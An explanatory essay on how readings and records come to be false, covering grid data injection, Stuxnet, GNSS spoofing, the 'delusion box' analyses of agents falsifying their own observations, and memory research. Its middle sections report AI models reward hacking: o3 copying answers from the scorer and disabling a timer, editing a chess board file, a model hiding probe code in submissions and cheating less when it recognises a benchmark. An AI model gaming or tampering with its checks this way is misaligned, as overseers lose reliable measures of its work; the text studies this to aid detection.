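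With *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always falsify some readings without being detected. For the three flow meters that number is two, so any pair is enough. Far fewer meters can be enough in a grid, because most readings depend on only a few nearby quantities. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, for which the formula gives more than 800. In most cases, ten meters were enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

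Someone who cannot alter enough meters to make the readings fully consistent can still hide a small change within the threshold's allowance for noise. Suppose each flow meter has a random error of 1 litre a minute, and the operator sets the threshold so that unaltered readings cause a false alarm 5% of the time. Raising only the first meter's reading by 2 litres a minute then triggers an alarm about 20% of the time. Averaging 16 sets of readings would clearly reveal this change, but no amount of averaging would reveal a perfectly consistent falsification.

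The theorem assumes that the adversary knows *H* and can change the chosen readings, both of which are hard to achieve. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations. The linear model also becomes less accurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect there, and experienced staff might notice an anomaly that the software accepts. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the weakness in the test by proof and simulation, but did not show that anyone had exploited it.

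### Stuxnet

The standard example of operators being shown false normal readings is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spin gas at very high speed and break easily. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found two quite different attacks in the code, one that raised the gas pressure and a later one that changed the rotor speed.

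In the pressure attack, the software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose. The false values would have reached the control room's screens and any automatic alarms, and the plant's own control program kept running with them as its input. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* also describes the earlier version as replaying normal values to keep the operators unaware.

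An attacker who replays genuine readings doesn't need to know *H* or do the calculation that Liu and colleagues describe, because readings recorded together are already consistent with one another. Replay works only while the operators expect steady conditions. It can be detected if someone checks for repetition, because random noise in real readings does not repeat exactly every 21 seconds, but a test that examines each set of readings separately will miss it.

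Langner says most accounts wrongly attribute the replay to the later version, which researchers discovered in 2010. That version suspended the normal control program for up to an hour, so the values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen displaying rotor speeds would have kept showing the figures from before the attack. This was less elaborate than a replay but probably good enough, because rotor speed is normally constant and operators would expect the number to stay the same. Langner suggests that staff could have heard well over a hundred centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets.

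How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem affecting at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner warns that the troubles in that year's inspection reports could have had another cause, since there is no information on how many controllers the software infected. The centrifuge problem also came after the change of method, so it is poor evidence that the replayed readings had any effect.

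The operators could also attribute broken centrifuges to ordinary failure. According to the institute, officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said that failure rates could reach ten percent a year. Langner thinks the pressure attack was designed to wear the rotors out, because destroying hundreds at once would have led engineers to the cause. If he is right, the attackers chose both the damage and the readings to fit the operators' model.

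### False positions in the air

Aircraft now routinely encounter falsified readings. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo broadcast weak radio signals that a receiver uses to compute its position and the time. *Jamming* drowns out these signals, which leaves the crew with an incomplete picture, though they usually know it is incomplete. *Spoofing* replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver computes a false position or time and gives the crew a false picture.

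IATA (2026), the international airline association, reported that spoofing incidents in its database rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, while jamming incidents rose by 67%. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, gives an EASA figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes a belief that the real number is 50 times the reported one. Because these figures count reports, part of the rise may come from crews getting better at recognising spoofing.

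Automatic measurement would be better, but it is harder for spoofing than for jamming. A lost signal is easy to count, but a spoofed receiver may appear to be working, sometimes without any cockpit warning. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data recorded by aircraft to give a provisional rate of 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up slightly from 56.1 in 2024. IATA was still developing a similar measure for spoofing when the assessment was published.

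A false position also affects the many other onboard systems that use it. EASA (2026) lists shifted clocks and false terrain warnings among the symptoms, and crews have responded to such warnings by climbing without telling air traffic control. The agency's table of 25 November 2026 lists 49 regions of airspace mainly affected by jamming or spoofing in the previous 30 days. IATA identifies military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Airliners are therefore often not the intended targets, which may explain why the falsification is often crude enough to notice.

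One of EASA's methods for finding spoofing searches the positions that aircraft broadcast for pairs so far apart that no aircraft could physically have flown between them in the time available. This catches a sudden jump to another country, but it would miss a false track that drifted away from the true one at a plausible speed, for the same reason that the sum check misses (15, 20, 35).

### A meter the adversary cannot reach

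If an adversary can alter every reading, comparing them doesn't protect the agent, so it needs at least one source the adversary can't alter. Protecting only the third flow meter doesn't secure both flows, because the adversary can produce (15, 15, 30) without altering that meter's reading. Protecting the first two is enough, since they determine both flows without the third. In general, the protected readings must determine every unknown by themselves, which takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns.

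Partial protection can still be useful. If the third meter is protected, nobody can falsify the total flow undetected, and an operator worried only about flooding may not care how that flow divides between the pipes. It makes sense to start by protecting the readings that the most dangerous decisions depend on.

IATA recommends cross-checking an aircraft's position against ground radio beacons, inertial navigation, the view outside and air traffic control. An inertial system works out the aircraft's movement from the accelerations it measures, so it needs no outside signal. But its errors accumulate, and many aircraft correct them with satellite positions. EASA warns that these combined positions may also deviate during spoofing. An inertial system corrected this way is therefore a poor check on the satellite signal.

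Even the ground beacons are not entirely independent of satellite navigation. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future and relies on ground equipment as a backup, but notes that very severe interference has affected the flights that inspect and calibrate those beacons. A protected sensor can also have an ordinary fault. If it then disagrees with three sensors whose readings have been falsified, the agent has to know which source it had reason to trust before the disagreement began.

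### Signed signals

A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Galileo has offered this check worldwide since 24 July 2025 through its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* describes OSNMA as the first such open service from any satellite navigation system. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

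OSNMA lets a receiver identify navigation data that did not come from Galileo, but it does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, as the centre states. A receiver calculates its position from both the data and the time each signal took to arrive. A genuine message that arrives late still has a valid signature, but each microsecond of delay adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance from the satellite.

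A second service is meant to close this gap by authenticating the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal testing began on 3 December 2025 and that the whole constellation would encrypt that signal by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the centre still described the service as a future development.

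Other channels have no such protection. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, found that weak authentication leaves text messages between pilots and the aviation authorities open to spoofing. Someone could, for example, send a false cancellation of a flight's clearance. Signatures would help a great deal there, because the pilot needs only the content of the message.

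A genuine sensor reading can still give an agent a false picture of the world. Suppose the tank's gauge signs every reading inside a sealed case, and nobody can forge the signature. Someone could still enclose the float in a wide tube and keep the water inside the tube at 150 cm while the tank fills around it. The gauge would measure 150 cm correctly, sign the reading and send it unaltered. The photograph taped in front of a camera works the same way. A signature protects a reading from changes on its way to the agent, but this kind of tampering happens before the sensor takes the reading.

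### A secret disturbance

An agent that can act on the thing it measures has another defence, which control engineers call *watermarking*. It adds small, secret random changes to its actions and checks that the readings respond to them. An old recording fails this check because it was made before the changes were chosen. A photograph or a tube of still water also fails, because neither responds to the agent's actions.

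Suppose the operator tosses a coin every hour and adjusts the drain so that the level ends the hour 2 cm higher (heads) or 2 cm lower (tails) than it otherwise would. For each hour, the operator takes the change in the gauge reading, subtracts the change that the flow model predicts without the adjustment, and reverses the sign if the coin came up tails. The results average about 2 cm if the readings are genuine, but about zero if they are replayed, because the old values are unrelated to the new tosses.

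The gauge's 4 cm error gives each hourly change an error of about 5.7 cm, so after 100 hours the average is uncertain by about 0.57 cm, which is enough to distinguish 2 cm from zero with some confidence. An adjustment of only 1 cm would disturb the tank less but take 400 hours to give an equally clear result. Either test would be far too slow to catch an attack that lasts an hour, though a more precise gauge would shorten both.

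The disturbance also has to stay secret from whoever controls the readings. Stuxnet's pressure attack sat between the plant's control program and its equipment, so it handled the commands as well as the sensor values. Replaying a simple recording would still have failed the test, but such software could in principle detect each disturbance in the commands and add the expected response to the readings. If someone made the disturbance by hand, outside the controller, the response would be harder to fake.

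Someone can falsify readings and still pass the test without knowing the secret. If they subtract 30 cm from every live reading, the readings still rise and fall with each coin toss, and the average response is still 2 cm. The test shows that the gauge is responding to the water, but not that it shows the right level. To find the 30 cm error, the operator has to measure the level separately, for example with a steel tape.

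## When does an agent have a reason to falsify its own readings?

Suppose the tank's owner pays the operator a bonus for every day the dial stays below 180 cm. The operator can earn it by managing the drain or by clamping the needle at 150. Clamping is easier and never fails. The outsiders who falsified readings wanted to mislead the operator, but an operator who clamps the needle knows that the reading is false. The operator has a reason to clamp it if they want a low reading, but not if they want a low water level.

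### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied whether an agent would choose to falsify its own readings, using an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. Every observation passes through the box on its way from the rest of the environment to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action, for example to show the same pleasant reading forever.

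Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents that get their utility in different ways. Each agent has unlimited computing power, starts with a probability for every environment that a computer could simulate, and takes whichever action has the highest expected future utility.

A *reinforcement-learning* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation, and that reward is its utility. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and *r* the average reward it would get if it had one but left it alone. If the box exists, using it pays 1 per step, so using it is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most

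*P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1

which generously assumes that an agent without a box would always get the full reward. Using the box is better once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.8, the agent will use the box by the time it is 83% sure that it has one.

A *goal-seeking* agent gets utility once, when its observations pass some test, and that utility halves with every step it takes before then. Suppose the goal is a dial reading of 150. Draining the tank takes ten steps, and using the box to fake the necessary observations takes three. The box is worth at least *P*/2³ and draining at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent fakes the reading if *P* is above 1/128, or just under 1%. The argument does not apply if the honest route is as short as the fake one.

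A *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as a constant 150. It can do this long before it understands its surroundings, because each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If all the environments with a box have a combined starting probability of 1/8 and the true environment has a starting probability of 1/1,024, the agent needs about three mistakes to conclude that it has a box and about ten to identify the true environment.

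A *knowledge-seeking* agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box from observations it programmed itself. With the same numbers, an agent that watched only observations it had faked would never get the remaining probability below 1/8, while one that studied the real environment could bring it close to 1/1,024. Ring and Orseau conclude that an ideal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently.

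"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and perceive the world, because it only has to falsify its reward and can leave the rest of the observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world.

A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box may stop pursuing its task but still respond to threats. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. Under simplifying assumptions, the best reinforcement-learning agent in such an environment sets the box to give the maximum reward and then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact.

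In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) writes that the arguments for the first three agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau agree, and call them statements and arguments instead of theorems and proofs. The arguments assume that the agent has already explored enough to think a delusion box likely. An agent that settles early into a good routine, like the advertiser who stops varying the budget, may never discover that it has a delusion box.

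### Valuing the water instead of the dial

Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for agents with many different goals, which knowledge-seeking does not. (A knowledge-seeking operator might flood the tank to see what happens.) He proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then assign utility to the states in that model. In the notation of the tank example, the utility of a history is

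Σ P(*s* | history) × *u*(*s*)

where *u*(*s*) is how good the world state *s* is, and the history includes the agent's own actions as well as its observations.

An operator who clamps the needle remembers doing so, and therefore knows that a reading of 150 is no evidence of the water level. Suppose an operator can prevent an overflow on 99% of days with a working gauge and on 90% with a clamped one, and that an unclamped needle stays below 180 on 95% of days. Two operators who both believe this can still choose differently, because they value different things. One who values a low reading will clamp the needle, since that raises the chance of a reading below 180 from 95% to 100%. One who values a dry floor will leave it alone, since clamping it would lower the chance of preventing an overflow from 99% to 90%.

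In Hibbard's main example, the agent scores a point whenever it matches a hidden on-off variable. The variable belongs to a system that cycles through seven patterns, except that one part flips at random 1% of the time. The agent can watch two other parts of the system or overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it always knows the hidden value. If it overwrites its observations for 100 steps, the random flips accumulate, and its best guess is right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its observations.

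The proof covers only this example, not a general class of agents. It also relies on the random flips, because an agent that had learned the pattern of a perfectly regular system would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description later picks out the right thing. For example, Hibbard describes an agent that gets utility when "John Smith is healthy" and so has to recognise both John Smith and health.

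### What the remedy removes

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem with causal diagrams. In the tank example, one chain of arrows runs from the operator's use of the drain to the water level, and another runs from the clamp to the relation between the level and the dial. Both continue to the dial and then the bonus. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain from the agent's action to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.

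Hibbard's proposal removes the arrow from the dial to the bonus. The dial now affects only the operator's belief, which determines the bonus. The clamp can still affect the bonus, but only through a belief that takes the clamp into account, so the operator no longer gains by faking a reading.

But the agent might then alter its own model until it believes that the tank is safe. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent judge every future outcome with its present model. Its future model then has no effect on the reward, so the agent has no reason to corrupt it. An agent that instead expects to act on its future model may have a reason to protect the present one, even from a useful correction.

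In a small grid example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera. A standard agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and then going to the goal. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds can prevent this, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, so tracking the real diamonds helps its model predict what it will see. If its observations never revealed where the diamonds were, its beliefs could not represent them.

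An agent has a stronger incentive to tamper when it and the reward system have separate sensors, because it can falsify the reward system's readings and keep its own accurate. For example, an operator with a private gauge can clamp the dial the owner reads without losing any information. If that dial were the only one, clamping it would also deprive the operator of useful information.

Even with Hibbard's remedy, the agent can judge the world only through its own model and observations. Suppose an agent learns about the tank during a year when the gauge works perfectly. "The water is low" and "the dial reads low" are then true on the same days, so the agent's concept of a low tank may be a concept of a low reading. That agent would clamp the needle and count it as a success. It may never have seen the evidence that could correct it, such as a measurement taken by lowering a steel tape into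 the water while the needle is clamped. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that the remedy needs an accurate model but adds that agents without one will have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair.

Caring about the water also does not protect an operator from an outsider who falsifies the gauge without the operator's knowledge.

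### Do trained agents want reward at all?

Ring and Orseau's agent seeks reward by definition. Developers of modern AI systems instead train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the resulting agent generally does not pursue reward. In the common training methods that the essay covers, reward changes the network, but the network need not represent it or pursue it. A network that earned its rewards by opening a drain may just have become good at opening drains. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

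This is a good objection to treating the delusion box as a forecast, and it has some experimental support. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead it gradually towards changing its own reward function. The model changed the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

There are two main replies. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that training can produce a network that itself runs a learning procedure, and that this procedure may optimise reward. The other reply relies on selection and doesn't require the agent to want anything in particular. If a network happens to clamp the needle during training and scores well, training makes clamping more likely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* extends this argument to motives. A system might come to want high reward, reinforcement of each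 action, or deployment, because these are simple goals that lead to good scores across many kinds of training task.

Turner now thinks direct reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models read about reward before this kind of training begins, so they could start with thoughts about earning reward, which the training could then reinforce.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this more directly at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the model's grader preferred one style of code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. They trained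 a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model is trying to satisfy only the other authority, each copy should write in the style that its documents attribute to that authority.

Both copies often followed the grader instead, and did so more as the reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed near zero in pairings without a grader. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

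This is evidence against a strong version of Turner's claim, at least for models that have not had safety training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately also count models that seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, so the result does not show that the model values approval for its own sake. A model can also try to please a grader without falsifying anything.

### The 2023 benchmarks for measurement tampering

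*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets of artificial cases, before there were many real ones to study. Each example contains a text, several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a hidden label recording whether it actually did. The measurements are all correct in a *trusted* set of simple examples, but in an *untrusted* set they may all be positive even when the outcome did not occur.

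| Dataset | Outcome to detect | How the measurements go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a vault simulated by a short program | The program replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, or rewrites the function that lists the contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The AI plans to fool an auditor, for example with a fake bank website |
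| Text properties | A passage meets the last in a list of conditions | Other conditions cause changes that look the same |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The program is wrong but passes every test |

For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. This example involves no tampering, so the word "tampering" fits some of the data only loosely.

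The task is to tell real successes from fake ones without seeing the labels in the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. To predict that a tampered measurement will be positive, a model may have to represent the tampering internally, and a detector might be able to find that representation. One method trains a simple classifier, or *probe*, on the model's internal states in cases where the measurements disagree. These cases often contain a failed attempt at tampering, so the probe might learn to recognise successful attempts too.

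The probe clearly beat simple baselines on the first three datasets, and it was the best method on the generated stories. It still performed well below a detector trained on the true labels. On function correctness, none of the new methods helped, and the simple baselines did better. In the function correctness and text properties examples, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence for a probe to learn from.

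Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper, and describe the datasets as artificial. Their design is still useful because a probe, unlike a consistency check, might detect tampering even when all the measurements agree.

### Models that alter their own tests

Real cases are now easy to find. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes a test in which the group asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system compared the program's answer with a correct one and timed the program. o3's program searched the scoring system's running code for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timer needed, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. This is manipulation in the sense used for the tank, because the timer's reading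 no longer depended on the program's speed.

Telling a model not to cheat did not reliably reduce cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for different instructions. The rate of cheating was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with an instruction to use methods that the task's designer likely intended.

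METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, so the cheating left it without a reliable measure of the model's ability.

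In a chess experiment by the research group Palisade, o3 had to beat a much stronger chess program. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that o3 edited the file that stored the board, and that it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs. It won no games fairly. This is a borderline case of falsification. In a computer game the file is the position, so the program that reads the file reads it correctly, but it would be false to conclude that o3 reached a winning position by playing chess.

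Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. High rates are therefore not inevitable. These figures overstate tampering with measurements, since Gray Swan also counts other misconduct, such as crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using.

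Low cheating rates in tests may also be misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made a correct verdict of cheating look like a grading error. These are tentative results from a few days' work, and the comparison comes from a single environment. If they hold up, a low cheating rate partly measures whether the model recognises the test.

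Detection is easier when the cheating is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files, and a language model acting as a judge was highly effective at spotting the unambiguous cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with similar shortcuts, including tampering with the scoring functions. Rogero quotes its finding that the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits. Monitors can read that reasoning, but if developers train a model to avoid the monitors' objections, it may learn to hide its reasons and keep cheating.

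None of these cases shows that a model pursues reward for its own sake. o3 may have disabled the timer because it had learned to make tasks look finished, without pursuing the reward signal that trained it. This supports Turner's view of the motive. But the timer's reading is false whatever the motive, so people still can't rely on it.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known human version of the delusion box in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His *experience machine* can give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, believing everything is really happening. Nozick thought people have good reason to refuse to use it, because they care about more than how their lives feel.

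Surveys suggest that people are reluctant to enter an experience machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. Only 16% of the students Dan Weijers surveyed said they would enter the machine in Nozick's version. When Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, roughly half said they would stay. If their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% said they would stay. Those people may still value reality, but not enough to live in prison for it.

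Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, argues that the usual story leaves out too much. Life in a simulation with other conscious people, in which everyone knows the truth, might involve very little falsehood. He prefers a harsher case, in which the person is alone, the person's friends are crude puppets, and the machine supplies false evidence even about the simulated world. A physicist in this machine would enjoy a career full of discoveries, but the machine would fake her data and hide her mistakes from her.

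Carlsmith would usually leave such a machine for a real life that was moderately less pleasant. He thinks caring about contact with reality is legitimate but not compulsory, and if a friend preferred the machine, he would be happy for the friend to have one. He hesitates if the real world would leave him listless or permanently exhausted, and he admits he can't clearly say what "contact" means beyond accurate representation.

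Someone who thinks only experience matters can reasonably discount some of these intuitions. If a real life and a fake one feel exactly the same, anyone who gives even a little weight to reality will choose the real one, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. How much pleasure a person would give up for a real life is better evidence of how much they care about reality.

An agent that values only its experience has a reason to falsify its readings whenever it can do so safely. It still needs some true beliefs, such as whether the machine producing its experience has a reliable power supply, just as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent still watches for threats to its code. An operator who will be standing under a tank when it overflows has a reason not to clamp the needle on its gauge, because the false reading won't prevent the overflow.

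An agent that values the facts has a reason to refuse the machine only while it can tell what it is choosing. If the machine erases the agent's memory of the choice, the agent will be as content inside as anyone else, so it has to take precautions before it enters. Valuing a fact is also different from valuing knowledge of it. Hibbard's agent keeps watching because watching improves its decisions, whereas Carlsmith's physicist would want to look even if nothing could be done. If the drain rusted shut and nothing could be done about the water, an operator who cared only about the water would have no reason to look at the gauge or to clamp it.

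## How do stored records and memories come to be false?

Even an operator who maintains the gauge and never clamps it depends on the logbook to know what happened on earlier shifts. Records are harder to check than readings. The operator can read the gauge again, but often the only evidence of last night's water level is the log entry.

### Five ways an entry can fail

Suppose the evening shift logs the water level for the morning shift. The entry can give the morning shift a false picture in five ways:

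| Failure | Example in the logbook |
|---|---|
| False when made | The float is stuck, so the operator writes 150 while the water stands at 188 |
| Decay | Damp blurs 188 until it looks like 138 |
| Out of date | The operator correctly writes 188 at 6 p.m., but by 6 a.m. the water stands at 197 |
| Changed in summary or recall | The entry is "188, drain may be blocked", and the weekly summary has "188, drain blocked" |
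| Altered | Someone changes 188 to 158 |

A record may be false from the start because of an earlier problem, such as a stuck gauge, a wrong model or a lie. It may also become false later, through decay or alteration. Both count as manipulation, by the convention that the term includes accidents to stored data. Decay more often leaves a gap than a falsehood, because the damage is usually noticeable.

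An out-of-date entry misleads a reader who takes it for the current level, and more so as it ages. Suppose the level changes at random by about 3 cm an hour (one standard deviation), with no overall trend. As with repeated readings, the variances add, so after *t* hours the entry is a guide to the current level with an error of

√(4² + 3² × *t*) cm

where 4 cm is the gauge's own error. After 12 hours this is about 11 cm. If the tank has a warning mark at 196 cm, an entry of 188 implies a 2% chance that the water is above the mark at the time of writing and a 24% chance the next morning. The old entry is still useful, but the morning shift can only allow for its age if the evening shift wrote down the time.

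A record loses information gradually when each summary is made from the previous one. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the word "may", the tenth has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing it. A tenth summary made directly from the original entry would have a 90% chance.

### The misinformation effect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is that remembering an event normally generates new content instead of retrieving an unchanged record. This need not make memory unreliable, and the encyclopedia reports little evidence that it generally does. But it allows other people's accounts to become part of a memory, and the person has no original record to check it against.

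Psychologists study this with an experiment that goes back to a 1978 study by Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues. Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026), in *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, describe its three phases:

1. Participants witness an event. In Loftus's study, they saw a car at a stop sign.
2. They receive information about the event with some details changed. In Loftus's study, the stop sign became a yield sign.
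3. They answer questions about what they originally saw.

People who receive a false detail about a past event often report it as part of that event. The difference between their reports and those of people who received no false detail is called the *misinformation effect*, and hundreds of studies have replicated it.

Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. Some witnesses may never have noticed the original sign, in which case the false account fills a gap without altering a memory. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, review this explanation and others, including one in which witnesses remember the yield sign correctly but mistake its source, thinking they saw it when they only heard about it. Battista and colleagues add a third possibility, that both memories survive and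 the newer one comes to mind more easily. Which explanation is right affects what could help, because no warning can recover a detail the witness never noticed, but a witness who is confused about the source might do better after thinking about where the detail came from.

Even people who can recall their own lives in extraordinary detail were susceptible to false memories in a study that Brassil and colleagues cite.

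Battista and colleagues showed 184 students a two-minute video in which a professor accidentally touches a student's hand or shoulder. A day later, they told some of the students that the professor was working on teaching materials, and others that the professor was under investigation for sexual harassment. The second group made more memory errors, judged the touch as more inappropriate and recommended harsher punishment. Their harsher judgement did not necessarily come from false memories, because someone who remembers the video perfectly could still see an ambiguous touch differently after hearing about an investigation.

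### Repeated events and late warnings

Most experiments of this kind use a single event, but an operator's nights at the tank are much alike. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, studied the harder case of similar, repeated events. They recruited 309 people and analysed data from 298. Participants watched four short videos of surveillance missions that followed the same pattern but differed in details such as the location. They then watched another supposed agent describe the first mission. Of eight details that the experimenters varied, she gave two correctly, two only vaguely and four falsely. Two of the false details came from one of the other missions, and two were entirely new.

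Before the memory tests, about half the participants read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes and an instruction to rely on their own memory of the first mission. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, answered specific questions and took a multiple-choice test.

Participants gave fewer correct answers about the details that the agent had got wrong. The false information accounted for 3% of the variation in correct answers for free recall, 5% for the specific questions and 6% for multiple choice, after setting aside the variation that other factors explained (partial eta squared).

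Even those figures overstate the damage. In the multiple-choice test, participants without a warning got an average of 1.49 out of two details right if the agent had described them correctly, 1.17 if she had been vague, and 1.16 or 1.12 if she had been wrong. Most of the difference therefore arose because accurate repetition raised scores, as Smołka and Rubínová acknowledge, and very little because false statements lowered them. Participants sometimes chose her false details, but some of those choices may have been guesses.

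The warning did not increase the number of correct answers on any test. It reduced the choice of false details only on the multiple-choice test, and only for details that were entirely new, from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two, or about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.33). For false details taken from another mission, the change from 0.34 to 0.31 could easily be due to chance. This makes sense because participants had seen those details, though in a different video, so asking themselves whether they had seen or only heard them would not help.

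The positive result deserves some caution because it was one among many tests, and because Smołka and Rubínová added the prediction about new details after data collection had begun, though before they analysed any data. Their warning was mild. Studies of single events have found larger benefits from warnings, especially when people were told that misinformation was present and why.

Participants also made mistakes even when nobody had misled them. When the agent had been vague about a detail, participants without a warning chose a detail from the wrong mission an average of 0.63 times out of two, more often than they chose any of her false details. The test offered three such options per question, so there were more ways to make this mistake. Similarly, an operator could remember Tuesday's blocked drain as Wednesday's without having been told anything misleading about it.

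### Keeping a belief and losing its grounds

An agent can also remember a fact but forget its reasons for believing it. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, the philosopher Weatherson (2015) gives the example of his own knowledge that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 baseball World Series. He was in Australia at the time, did not see them win and does not remember learning that they had. His belief is true and seems reasonable, but it is hard to say what now makes it reasonable. Philosophers call this the *problem of forgotten evidence*.

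The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main views of what justifies a belief based on memory. *Externalists* hold that facts outside a person's mind can help justify the belief. Many of them think it is enough that human memory is a reliable process, even if the person cannot say why they believe something. *Internalists* hold that only the person's mental life counts, and can reply that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it. Weatherson thinks that an agent retains some facts about the past as evidence and can reason from them without first inferring them from how things seem now.

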